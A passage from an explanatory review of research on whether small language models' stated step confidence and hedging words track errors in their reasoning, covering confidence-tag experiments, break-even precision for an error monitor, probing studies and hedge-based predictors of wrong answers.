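For Qwen, on-track confidence at the first error was 9.2 points higher than the product of the step confidences up to that step. A model that wrote 95% for everything and made its first error at step 3 would show about the same excess, since three steps at 95% multiply to 86%. The excess was only 1.7 points for Llama, 0.7 for Phi-4 and 0.6 for Mistral, mainly because those models wrote nearly 100% for every step.

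Theron also tested a hypothesis that he calls the confidence ratchet. It proposes that when confidence does drop at an error, it then bounces back more strongly than it would after a harmless drop, and so hides the problem. He measured the rebound as the share of the lost confidence that returned at the next step:

$$R = \frac{g_{k+1} - g_k}{g_{k-1} - g_k}$$

where *g* is on-track confidence and *k* is the step with the dip. If confidence goes from 95% to 80% and then to 92%, it has recovered 12 of the 15 points it lost, so *R* is 0.8.

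He compared 53 dips at a first error with 64 dips in error-free traces, adjusting for the size of the dip and the confidence before it. Confidence rebounded by 0.07 less after errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 less to 0.12 more, so there was no sign of a ratchet. This result is mainly about Llama, which supplied 88 of the 117 dips. Confidence dipped too rarely in the other models to tell what happens afterwards.

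### Writing the doubt in for the model

In the second half of the study, Theron set both tags at the first wrong step to 95%, 50% or 10%. Each model then continued each trace from that point eight times per condition. As a stronger prompt, he kept the original tags and added a sentence such as "Wait, I think Step 3 contains an error."

He ran everything twice, once with the ordinary instructions and once with an added rule telling the model to re-examine its earlier steps and fix any error if its on-track number was below 50%. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer, first without the rule and then with it.

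| After the wrong step | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tags | 21.4 / 26.2 | 13.4 / 15.5 | 6.6 / 6.9 | 3.0 / 2.0 |
| Both tags 95% | 21.2 / 23.0 | 10.6 / 16.6 | 4.7 / 6.9 | 2.0 / 3.5 |
| Both tags 50% | 25.9 / 37.2 | 16.1 / 23.9 | 7.8 / 7.5 | 23.0 / 24.0 |
| Both tags 10% | 27.5 / 38.0 | 20.8 / 32.5 | 8.4 / 9.4 | 24.5 / 38.5 |
| "Wait, I think Step … contains an error." | 37.0 / 39.1 | 35.2 / 33.6 | 13.3 / 14.2 | 43.0 / 42.5 |

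A 10% tag led to more repairs than a 95% tag in every model and under both sets of instructions. With the rule in place, the 10% tag worked nearly as well as the explicit warning in every model except Mistral, even though it gave no hint of what was wrong.

The models did respond to the 10% tag. If they had ignored it, their high numbers might not have mattered much. But a low number at the right moment would have helped, and the models almost never wrote one. A program that backtracks only when the model reports doubt will therefore miss nearly every error.

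However, the 10% tag made the models reconsider almost as often after valid steps as after wrong ones. Theron searched the continuations for signs of reconsideration such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate", and 94 of 100 matches checked by hand were genuine. With the rule and a 10% tag, 92% of Llama's continuations contained such a word, whether the step was wrong or valid. For Phi-4 the figure was 84% in both cases, and for Qwen it was 47% after wrong steps and 42% after valid ones.

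Reconsidering also led to a repair less than half of the time. In some of those repairs, the model may not have found the mistake, since it could have redone its working a different way and got it right.

### How often an alarm has to be right

A low confidence tag reduces accuracy when the reasoning so far is correct. Theron repeated the experiment on traces without errors, cut at similar points. With the ordinary instructions, changing the tag from 95% to 10% lowered the share of continuations that reached the right answer from 92.6% to 89.1% for Qwen, 81.8% to 68.8% for Llama, 69.7% to 62.1% for Mistral and 93.8% to 75.7% for Phi-4. With the rule, Llama's share fell further, from 76.2% to 53.4%.

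Suppose that a separate program monitors the trace and writes a 10% tag after any step it suspects. Its precision, π, is the share of flagged steps that are really wrong. The expected change in the solve rate at a flagged step is

$$E[\Delta] = \pi\,\Delta_{\text{err}} - (1-\pi)\,\Delta_{\text{clean}}$$

where Δ_err is the gain from doubting a wrong step and Δ_clean is the loss from doubting a valid one. Setting this to zero gives the break-even precision:

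$$\pi^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{err}} + \Delta_{\text{clean}}}$$

For Llama with the ordinary instructions, the gain is 20.8 − 10.6 = 10.2 points and the loss is 81.8 − 68.8 = 13.0 points, so

$$\pi^* = \frac{13.0}{10.2 + 13.0} = 56\%$$

If 60% of the flags are right, using the tags corrects about 6.1 attempts and makes about 5.2 correct ones wrong. If only 50% are right, it corrects 5.1 and makes 6.5 wrong.

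| Break-even precision | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 35.8% | 56.0% | 67.3% | 44.6% |
| With the rule | 27.7% | 58.9% | 81.4% | 20.5% |

The thresholds vary a lot between models, so a monitor that improves Qwen's results could worsen Mistral's. The 20.5% for Phi-4 is the least certain because it is based on only 25 wrong traces and 18 error-free ones.

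Among the dips in Llama's confidence that Theron counted for the rebound test, 44 came at a first error and 44 came in error-free traces. Used as an alarm for errors, these dips have a precision of about 50%, below the 56% Llama needs to break even. The estimate is rough because it leaves out dips elsewhere in the faulty traces, but it suggests that even Llama, the most informative of the four models, would gain nothing from acting on its own dips.

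The real thresholds may be higher than the formula gives. It compares a 10% tag with a 95% tag, but a monitor would normally choose between writing 10% and leaving the trace unchanged. With its original tags, Llama reached the right answer in 13.4% of continuations, so the gain from writing 10% falls to 7.4 points. If the harm stayed at 13.0 points, the break-even precision would be 64%.

False alarms also add up over the valid steps before an error. As Theron points out, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of valid steps has only a 77% chance of raising no false alarm in five valid steps. The chance falls to 0.6% over a hundred valid steps. A monitor for the long traces of reasoning models would need a far lower false-alarm rate than one for six-step derivations.

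### How far the result extends

Theron's study covers small models from 2024, up to 15 billion parameters, that don't reason at length. Reported confidence varied least in Phi-4, the largest, so there is no sign that size helps within this range. Theron warns against extending the findings to much larger models or to reasoning models.

The format may also have made the numbers vary less. Each model could see all its earlier tags as it wrote the next one, and after writing 95% three times it could easily write it again, whatever the step contained. One could check this by looking only at the 334 errors in step 1, where there was no earlier number to copy. Theron also recorded only the number that the model wrote, not the probabilities behind it, so he would have missed small changes.

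His choice of problems makes the test harder than usual, because a model gains less from reporting lower confidence on the problems it tends to fail. This seems right for testing whether confidence can be used to locate a faulty step.

That leaves the question of why the numbers stay high. Theron offers three explanations, and his results can't decide between them:

- Having written a step, the model tends to continue as though the step were correct.
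- The model isn't able to check the step.
- The model registers the error internally, but this doesn't affect the number it writes.

He suggests testing the first explanation by showing the model its own steps in a new prompt, without the tags, and asking for its confidence.

### Asking about each step separately

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on three models. They asked each model whether a given step was correct and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. On MoreHopQA, whose questions require linking several facts, they measured how well this confidence separated the first wrong step from correct steps. The AUROC was 51.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, 51.5% for the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 50.9% for Phi-4-reasoning, also a reasoning model.

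So a separate question did no better than Theron's tags, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. The labels came from GPT-4o, though, and any mistakes in them would pull the AUROC towards 50%.

The same test gives some support to the third explanation. Token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities were while it wrote the step, detected first errors with an AUROC of 56% for Llama, 60% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 68% for Phi-4-reasoning. The models' token probabilities therefore contained some information about the error that was missing from their answers to the direct question. But this may not generalize, because entropy was at or below chance on two sets of mathematics problems, where the test covered all wrong steps and not only the first.

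Liu and colleagues told the models to write their solution as a structured list of short steps, with no other explanation, and scored the entries in that list, so this is still not a test of long traces.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, looked for the missing information in the hidden states of four small instruction-tuned models and a version of Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode on. They used arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced one of the model's earlier answers with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. They trained probes to distinguish these altered conversations from the originals.

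The probes had an AUROC above 98% for every model, but the four instruction-tuned models never hedged in their text in 258 responses each, and the thinking version hedged in 1.9% of its responses. When the researchers asked for a confidence, the models gave values at the two extremes of the scale, and wrong final answers were about equally common at both.

Goel and colleagues conclude that the models know about the error without saying so. The evidence for "know" is weaker than the 98% suggests. A probe reached about 91% using only the average of the input token vectors, taken before the model's first layer had processed them. At that point the model has done no reasoning, so the probe must have been using the words and digits themselves. Planted errors can change these in detectable ways, for instance by giving an answer one digit too many or the wrong unit. The probes still worked on types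 of error missing from their training data, including answers that were off by one, where they reached 92% to 99%. So some of the signal may be more general, but it's hard to say how much.

The probes also couldn't predict whether the planted error would spoil the final answer (AUROC 47% to 53%). There was probably a problem with the setup when thinking was on. Qwen3-4B solved only 13% of the unaltered problems with thinking on, compared with 29% with it off, and wrote about 90 tokens per response on the altered ones, far fewer than in a normal reasoning trace.

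### Long traces by reasoning models

No published test appears to compare a reasoning model's own step-by-step confidence with labelled errors in the long traces it normally writes. In the closest work, He and colleagues asked models to list the faulty sections in traces by QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. This measures whether a model can find errors when told to look for them, which is easier than noticing them unprompted.

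The models did badly. GPT-4-turbo had the highest F1 score, at 41%. The reasoning models had no advantage. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28%, o1-preview 27% and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 16%. Scores fell as the traces got longer. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better at this.

DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models. It may be worse at spotting its own mistakes, or its traces may have been harder for any model to check. Only 3% of the errors in its traces were calculation errors, compared with 18% in QwQ's, and most models detected calculation errors more easily than any other kind.

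After an error, reasoning models do at least react in words. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed errors in models' own output and recorded how they continued. For several reasoning models, the most common first token was a correction marker such as "Wait". This is more of a response than Theron saw in the confidence his models reported, but such words are only useful as a warning if they are much rarer after valid steps. A study by He and colleagues found that about 68% of the reflections in its long traces didn't lead towards the right answer.

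### Locating an error and repairing it

Theron's results fit an older finding that models struggle to find logical mistakes, even in clear-cut cases. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reported this for the best models of the time. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was and had it backtrack to that point, its performance improved on all five reasoning tasks. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models had trouble locating the first error in a student's solution even when they were given a correct solution.

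The strongest models are now better at finding errors in a finished solution. When Theron tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge and gave it the reference solution, it identified the exact location of the first error in most cases. Theron didn't test whether these models would lower their own confidence as they make a mistake.

How a model responds to an error also seems to depend on whose error it is. *Self-Correction Bench* found that models often leave an error alone in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from someone else. The blind-spot rate measures this gap, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an average rate of 64.5% across fourteen open models. Adding the single word "Wait" reduced the rate by 89.3%. This resembles the effect of Theron's 10% tag, in that a small prompt brought out an ability the models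 didn't use by default.

But locating an error doesn't guarantee that the model will fix it. When Theron told his models which step was wrong, they reached the right answer in 13% to 43% of continuations. Goel and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B on 65 traces with planted errors. Telling the model to recheck the work changed none of the outcomes. Having it rewrite the previous step corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 right answers wrong.

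Reasoning models can fail in the same way. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted flawed reasoning into the traces of R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and let the models continue. Some of this reasoning addressed the right problem but reached a wrong answer. The models were poor at recognising these attempts as wrong when asked and at recovering from them. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy considerably, but to no more than about half of what the models achieved without the flawed reasoning.

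Other insertions were about an entirely different question. The larger models identified these almost perfectly when asked, yet accuracy still collapsed when the same text appeared in their own traces. They could locate the problem but didn't recover from it, the reverse of what Tyen and colleagues found. The researchers read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures after short insertions of this kind. In 29 of them, the model re-evaluated its reasoning at least once, but it only checked details within the irrelevant line of thought and never detected that it was answering the wrong question.

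## Do words of doubt match the model's internal uncertainty?

Theron's models kept reporting high confidence at steps where they made mistakes. A model that rarely lowers its reported confidence might still write "maybe" or "I'm not sure" where its reasoning is shaky, and long traces contain a lot of such language. In reasoning models, these hedges match internal uncertainty only loosely, and how loosely depends on how researchers estimate that uncertainty. Hedges predict whether the final answer will be wrong better than they track internal uncertainty.

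### Scoring how sure a step sounds

In June 2026, Gani and colleagues published a comparison of wording and internal confidence in long traces. They split each trace at blank lines and had a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate each step's decisiveness from 0 to 1. The judge's prompt includes scored examples, such as 0.689 for "Joris Delle was probably born in Épinal, France", 0.506 for a sentence calling the odds "about even", and 1.0 for "The answer is 100".

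The judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.88 on 300 short factual answers containing hedges, and at 0.63 on 759 longer passages. Neither set consisted of reasoning traces, in which many sentences are questions or plans. One example in the judge's prompt gives a pair of questions a score of 0.011. The judge may therefore rate "What is 150 divided by 60?" as very unsure, although the sentence doesn't express doubt.

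### Three estimates of internal confidence

This invented step from the train problem illustrates how the three estimates work: "So the first leg probably takes 2 hours 50 minutes."

The first estimate uses token probabilities and comes from DeepConf, the method in *Deep Think with Confidence*. At each position *i*, it takes the *k* most probable next tokens and averages their log-probabilities, with the sign reversed:

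$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

Gani and colleagues calculated the score from the top five tokens at each position. The score is high when one candidate dominates, because the other four then have very low probabilities. If the top candidate has a probability of 0.99 and the others have 0.0025 each, the score is 4.8. If all five have 0.2, it is 1.6. They averaged these scores over the step, divided by 8 and capped the result at 1, so the confidence lies between 0 and 1 but isn't a probability. For example, a step that averages 4.8 has a confidence of 0.60, even if the model gave 99% to its top token at every position.

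The second estimate brings in hidden states and earlier steps. Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, designed it so that a confident later step couldn't hide doubt about an earlier one. As Gani and colleagues applied it, the method has three stages:

1. Compare the hidden state of each token in the previous step with that of each token in the current step, and keep the pairs that are similar enough.
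2. Average the probabilities of the current tokens in those pairs. This gives the local confidence, *q*. Tokens that appear in several pairs count more than once.
3. Mix the local confidence with the running confidence, *p*, from the previous step:

$$p_i = \delta q_i + (1-\delta)\,p_{i-1}$$

Gani and colleagues set δ to 0.4. If the invented step has a local confidence of 0.60 and the running confidence was 0.90, the new running confidence is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.78. A low-confidence step lowers the running confidence only part of the way to its own value, but the effect carries over into later steps.

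In this method, the hidden states only select which tokens count, and the confidence itself comes from token probabilities. Gani and colleagues therefore somewhat overstate the method when they describe it as a measure of what the hidden states encode. Mao and Venkat tested it on final answers, not on single steps. With Qwen3-8B on Chinese exam mathematics, its ECE was 3.6 points, compared with 14.0 for a plain average over tokens. With Gemma3-12B on causal reasoning, it was barely better than the plain average (11.0 against 11.3).

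The third estimate measures whether the model would write the same thing again. The researchers cut the trace just before a step, sampled ten continuations of up to 200 tokens, and had a small model judge whether each was consistent with the original step. If nine of the ten are consistent, the confidence is 0.90. Because every continuation starts from the same prefix, the researchers didn't need to match steps between separate attempts. To limit computation, they did this for at most 20 steps per trace.

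### The faithfulness score

The faithfulness of a step is one minus the gap between its decisiveness, *D*, and its estimated internal confidence, *C*:

$$F(s_i) = 1 - |D(s_i) - C(s_i)|$$

Suppose the judge gives the invented step a decisiveness of 0.65.

| Estimate | Internal confidence | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Hidden states | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
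| Sampling | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The step is wrong, but that has no effect on any of these scores.

A trace's score is the average over its steps. For a whole dataset, Gani and colleagues sorted the traces by average confidence, divided them into groups of equal size, and averaged the faithfulness in each group. They then weighted each group's average, *f*, by the width of the confidence range it covered, *w*:

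$$\text{cMFG}^* = \frac{\sum_j w_j f_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights stop a model that is nearly always confident from scoring high just by always sounding confident. They don't help much when confidence covers a narrow range, which is common in reasoning models. Suppose confidence is constant within each trace and spread evenly across traces from 0.60 to 0.90, and every step has a decisiveness of 0.75. The average gap is 0.075, so the dataset score is 0.925, even though the wording carries no information about confidence. A better test is whether decisiveness and confidence rise and fall together.

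### A weak match at the level of steps

The study covered seven models and five datasets, with about 1,000 questions from most of the datasets. It tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-8B (a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces) and QwQ-32B, on all five datasets and used the other models for narrower comparisons.

Across steps, decisiveness had an average rank correlation of 0.445 with the token estimate, 0.210 with the hidden-state estimate and 0.163 with the sampling estimate. So steps that sounded less sure tended to have lower internal confidence, but there were many exceptions, especially for the hidden-state and sampling estimates. For whole traces, the correlation rose to 0.631 with the token estimate and fell to 0.104 with the sampling estimate.

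The token estimate may match best partly because the hedges affect it. *Deep Think with Confidence* describes "wait" and "however" as low-confidence tokens. A sentence containing "perhaps" could have contained "maybe" or "probably" instead, which spreads out the probabilities at that position. The same word then lowers both the judge's rating and the token score, whatever the model's confidence in the claim. Recalculating the correlation without the hedging words would show how much of it remains.

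Decisiveness also had little to do with how hard the dataset was:

| Dataset | DeepSeek-R1-8B: accuracy | DeepSeek-R1-8B: decisiveness | QwQ-32B: accuracy | QwQ-32B: decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 76% | 0.67 | 82% | 0.62 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 64% | 0.67 | 65% | 0.54 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 63% | 0.83 | 87% | 0.75 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 40% | 0.74 | 47% | 0.68 |
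| HLE (expert questions) | 6% | 0.68 | 11% | 0.55 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B's wording was slightly more confident on HLE, where nearly all its answers were wrong, than on LegalBench, where three-quarters were right. Both models' wording was most confident on mathematics, which may reflect how people write mathematics more than it reflects the models' confidence.

Prompting didn't improve the match. One prompt asked the models to express their uncertainty as they perceived it. Another added a system message claiming that the model was precisely aware of its internal uncertainty, and listed 17 phrases with their values, from "almost certain" (0.92) to "almost no chance" (0.07). With both, DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy on AIME rose from 63% to 77%, but its faithfulness there changed by less than 0.01 under all three estimates. The average change in faithfulness across models and datasets was close to zero.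 An earlier study had found that such prompts helped models without reasoning training.

### Reasoning training changed the wording more than the confidence

Gani and colleagues also compared two instruction-tuned models with versions of them that other researchers had trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. On SuperGPQA, the results were:

| | Qwen2.5-7B: instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B: reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B: instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B: reasoning |
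|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | 0.959 | 0.584 | 0.804 | 0.463 |
| Confidence, hidden states | 0.911 | 0.925 | 0.841 | 0.888 |
| Confidence, token probabilities | 0.909 | 0.822 | 0.739 | 0.787 |
| Dataset faithfulness, hidden states | 0.884 | 0.642 | 0.821 | 0.529 |
| Dataset faithfulness, token probabilities | 0.854 | 0.682 | 0.797 | 0.602 |
| Median length in tokens | 800 | 8,100 | 800 | 7,300 |

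After training, Qwen2.5 sounded far less sure, while one estimate of its internal confidence rose slightly and the other fell by 0.087. Llama also sounded less sure, but both estimates of its internal confidence rose. The models seem to have picked up DeepSeek-R1's hesitant style without becoming less certain in the same places.

The fall in faithfulness is harder to interpret. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 nearly always sounded sure and was nearly always internally confident, so its high faithfulness score doesn't show that its wording followed its confidence. The reasoning versions probably also wrote many more questions and announcements of checks, which the judge could score as indecisive. They were trained to imitate another model's text, and reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, might affect the wording differently.

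Training text can also have the opposite effect. The wording of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, expressed much less confidence than its token probabilities suggested. DeepSeek-R1-8B has the same base model but was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Its wording was more confident and its token confidence was lower, which raised faithfulness on HLE from 0.546 to 0.785. Two models with the same base can therefore use the same hedge at quite different levels of confidence.

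### When the estimates disagree

In one LegalBench example, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence about a power of attorney overruled an earlier court decision. In its trace, it wrote that it was uncertain and that the lack of case details made the matter speculative, and it then correctly answered "No". The average decisiveness of its wording was 0.565. The model's confidence was 0.676 by the token estimate, 0.726 by the hidden-state estimate and 0.880 by the sampling estimate, so the same wording had a faithfulness of 0.870, 0.747 or 0.615, respectively.

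The estimates differ because they measure different things. A high token score means that few other words were likely to come next. A high sampling score means that the model would probably take the same step again, whether or not the step is good. On a MuSR question about where a character would look for a logbook, QwQ-32B wrote a three-step trace, got the answer wrong, and had a sampling confidence of 1.0. DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote 147 steps, got it right, and had a sampling confidence of 0.535. When there are many reasonable next steps, a model's choice can vary without indicating doubt about any of them.

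The study's conclusion about which of the two models is more faithful also depends on the estimate used. DeepSeek-R1-8B was more faithful by the first two estimates, and QwQ-32B was slightly more faithful by the third. There is no independent measure of internal uncertainty to determine which estimate is right. The models may also have no single internal level of confidence for their words to match.

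Whether the models overstate or understate their confidence depends on how the internal confidence scores are scaled. When measured with token probabilities, internal confidence exceeded decisiveness in 54% of cases and fell short of it in 31%, so the models appeared to understate their confidence. But the researchers chose the divisor of 8 based on the range of scores in early experiments. Dividing by 10 would lower QwQ-32B's average confidence from 0.69 to about 0.56, below its average decisiveness of 0.63. Rank correlations are more reliable because the divisor hardly affects them.

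Low token probabilities are also not the same as doubt about the answer. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* that token entropy fell at a similar rate in right and wrong solutions by two models without reasoning training. Grünefeld and colleagues found a similar pattern for Qwen 2.5 on grade-school problems, although the average curves for right and wrong solutions separated in places. Hedges could therefore be informative about the answer even if they don't match token confidence.

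### Counting hedges and checks

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, published in April, ignored internal confidence and tested whether the wording of a trace predicts a right answer. They counted hedges, such as "maybe" and "not sure", and signs of checking, such as "let me check" and "substitute back". The hedge-to-verify ratio of a trace *T* is

$$\text{HVR}(T) = \frac{h(T)}{v(T)+1}$$

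where *h* is the number of hedges and *v* the number of checks. A trace with six hedges and two checks has a ratio of 2, and one with six hedges and eleven checks has a ratio of 0.5. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model has followed it up.

Models hedge in different ways, so each one needs its own word lists. The researchers first had several language models propose typical hedging and checking words. They then took 90 traces from the model under test, without needing to know which answers were right, and collected phrases of one to three words that appeared in at least nine of the traces. They sorted these phrases by how close their meaning was to each set of starting words.

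The study covered seven reasoning models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, with 5,455 responses in all. Four of the models showed their full traces, but only summaries were available for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length of the trace | 69.6% |
| Agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers | 74.1% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 74.5% |
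| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 75.1% |
| Ratio and stated confidence combined | 79.0% |

The combined score standardises the two signals so that both count equally, then adds them. It did better than either signal alone, so the wording contains information that the stated number lacks. This was clearest in the smallest model, Qwen3 4B, where the ratio had an AUROC of 73% to 81%, compared with 63% to 67% for stated confidence. In gpt-oss-120b, stated confidence was the better signal on all three benchmarks.

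Traces with no hedges were right 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% of all responses. They made up a quarter of the total, but their share varied from 53% for Claude to under 1% for Gemini, where only four of the seven unhedged traces were right. Pandey and colleagues re-examined the 54 unhedged traces marked wrong and attributed 46 to faulty grading or ambiguous questions, which raises accuracy to 99.4%. They didn't re-examine the traces marked right, so the raw 96.1% is the safer number.

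The ratio gives one score per trace, so it can't locate a faulty step. It would also be easy to distort, since a prompt or further training could remove the hedges without improving the answers. Removing hedges from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces made its stated confidence too high.

Hedges in the final answer are a much weaker sign of error than hedges in the trace. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), people labeled the wording of five open-weight models' answers to 142 factual questions. Each question came in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, for an AUROC of 56%. Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting, and the questions differed from those in *SELFDOUBT*, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from reading the trace instead of the answer.

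### Labelling certainty sentence by sentence

Evidence at the level of sentences comes from Xu (2026), in *Can You Trust What I Think?*, a short paper presented at the AAAI conference. Xu had reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, write biographies, and analysed them in four stages:

1. A language model discarded sentences about planning, such as how to word the answer.
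2. It labelled each remaining sentence as speculation, low certainty or high certainty.
3. The trace and the biography were split into single facts, which an automated pipeline checked against Wikipedia.
4. A judge matched each fact in the biography to the sentences in the trace that supported it.

Facts that the trace stated with high certainty were more likely to appear in the biography and more likely to be true. The link with truth held only "to some degree", and only in models with at least 8 billion parameters. The paper gives no figures for either result, so we can't tell how strong the links are. Dropping facts with speculative or uncertain support could make the biographies more accurate, but it would also remove some true facts.

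Xu also asked the models to judge the facts they had written. They did better when they saw a fact alone than when they also saw the full trace, which tended to mislead them. A small separate classifier did best with both the fact and its supporting sentences, so the wording contained some useful information that the models didn't use well.

### Does writing down a doubt help?

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed that hedges help a model reason. A model can go wrong without producing a visible contradiction, and then nothing in its text prompts it to go back. If it writes "Wait, is that correct?", it continues from text that now includes the question, and a check is a natural next step. They call writing out doubt in this way epistemic verbalization.

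Their claim that doubt can't affect later reasoning until the model writes it down is too strong, because a language model can attend to the internal states it computed at earlier tokens as well as to the words. But their experiments support the weaker claim that written doubt could have a larger effect than unwritten doubt.

They took failed solutions by two base models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, cut them off at various points and added a short expression of doubt that didn't hint at the mistake. The models recovered from about 15% of the failures. When a solution was cut off 90% of the way through and nothing was added, the model almost never recovered. Because they used only failed solutions, they couldn't test whether adding doubt to correct reasoning lowers accuracy, as it did in Theron's models.

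Kim and colleagues then prevented two R1-Distill models from writing nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". Performance fell by around 10%, although the models sometimes wrote phrases such as "hold on" instead. Training R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 800 of its own correct traces that expressed no doubt lowered its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from 80% to 43%. The true effect may be much smaller, because the original model's score ranged from 50% to 80% depending on sampling settings alone.

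They also offer a proof that occasional doubts are enough to remove the model's uncertainty. Suppose that whenever the entropy of the answer, *H*, is above a threshold η, the model voices doubt with a probability of at least ρ per token, and each doubt lowers the entropy by at least δ. The expected number of tokens needed to reach the threshold is then at most

$$\frac{H_0 - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

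where *H*₀ is the starting entropy. With a starting entropy of 2, a threshold of 0.5, a 5% chance of doubt and a reduction of 0.1 each time, that is 300 tokens. The mathematics is simple, but the result depends on assuming that every doubt helps. Also, low entropy only means that the model has become certain, and it could be certain of a wrong answer.

Most doubts are false alarms. GPT-5 judged 320 traces from four reasoning models at points where the model had expressed doubt without a visible error. On average, it found the reasoning wrong at 24.4% of these points, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. That average is below all but one of the break-even precisions in Theron's study. Yet banning words of doubt made the models worse, so false alarms probably harm reasoning models less, perhaps because the models recheck the step, find it correct and continue.

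### How hedges can predict errors without matching uncertainty

Question difficulty can explain much of this, as it can for reported confidence. If a model hedges more on hard questions, the number of hedges predicts which answers are wrong, even if the hedges fall on random sentences and don't show which steps are wrong or where the model was unsure.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in three R1-Distill models. The models used more words of doubt on harder sets of mathematics problems, and the smallest wrote "wait" 75% more often than the largest on AIME 2024. Each AUROC in *SELFDOUBT* is for one model on one benchmark, so differences between benchmarks can't explain it, but differences between questions within a benchmark can. Comparing several attempts at the same question would control for those differences.

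The presence of a hedge may also be more informative than its wording. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) used agreement between sampled responses to measure the average internal confidence behind each hedging phrase in answers by 13 models on 11 datasets. The averages for different phrases were close together and shifted from one dataset to another. In Qwen3-32B, the phrases ranked in nearly the same order across datasets (a rank correlation of 0.88), but the correlation fell to 0.27 when sentences with no hedge were left out. The stable difference was therefore between hedging and not hedging, the same distinction that worked well in *SELFDOUBT*. Because the study examined answers rather than long traces, this explanation is only plausible for reasoning models.

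Expressing doubt can also change the outcome it is supposed to predict. If "I'm not sure" leads the model to find and fix a mistake, the hedge appears in a trace that ends with the right answer. Counting checks alongside hedges partly accounts for this, but a check only helps if the model might still change its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after models had settled on an answer.

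## Does high confidence mean that the answer is right, or that the model is ready to commit?

Suppose a model ends the train problem with "The train arrives at 13:15" and reports 96% confidence. That number could estimate the chance that 13:15 is right, or it could reflect how ready the model is to settle on that answer. An estimate of correctness should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and it should predict the model's later decisions only because models tend to keep answers that are probably right. A measure of readiness should predict those decisions well even when it barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

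Researchers have used "commitment" to mean three different things. Kumaran tested whether a model would give its answer to a user, which is clearly linked to the confidence it reports. Cheng and colleagues tested whether a model would stop reasoning, which is only weakly linked to reported confidence. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* tested whether a model's answer would still change, but didn't measure reported confidence.

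### Answering first and deciding later

Kumaran adapted a design from experiments on rats. The rat picks a side according to a smell, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. In Kumaran's version, a language model answers a question and, in a separate prompt, rates its confidence without being told what comes next. Later it is shown its answer again and decides whether a fictitious user should receive that answer or "I don't know".

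The same ratings can then predict two things, whether the answer was right and whether the model abstained. The decision–truth gap is the difference between the two AUROCs:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Four models without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B with thinking off) answered multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro. For comparison, Kumaran recorded the answer probability, the probability the model gave to its chosen option, rescaled to fit the model's accuracy on other questions.

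| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Median decision–truth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one of ten phrases | 53–65% | 13 points |
| Confidence from 0 to 100 | 51–68% | 20 points |
| Answer probability | 62–80% | 2 points |

Reported confidence predicted correctness only weakly, but it was much better at predicting whether the model would abstain. Answer probability predicted correctness better than reported confidence did, and it predicted abstention about as well.

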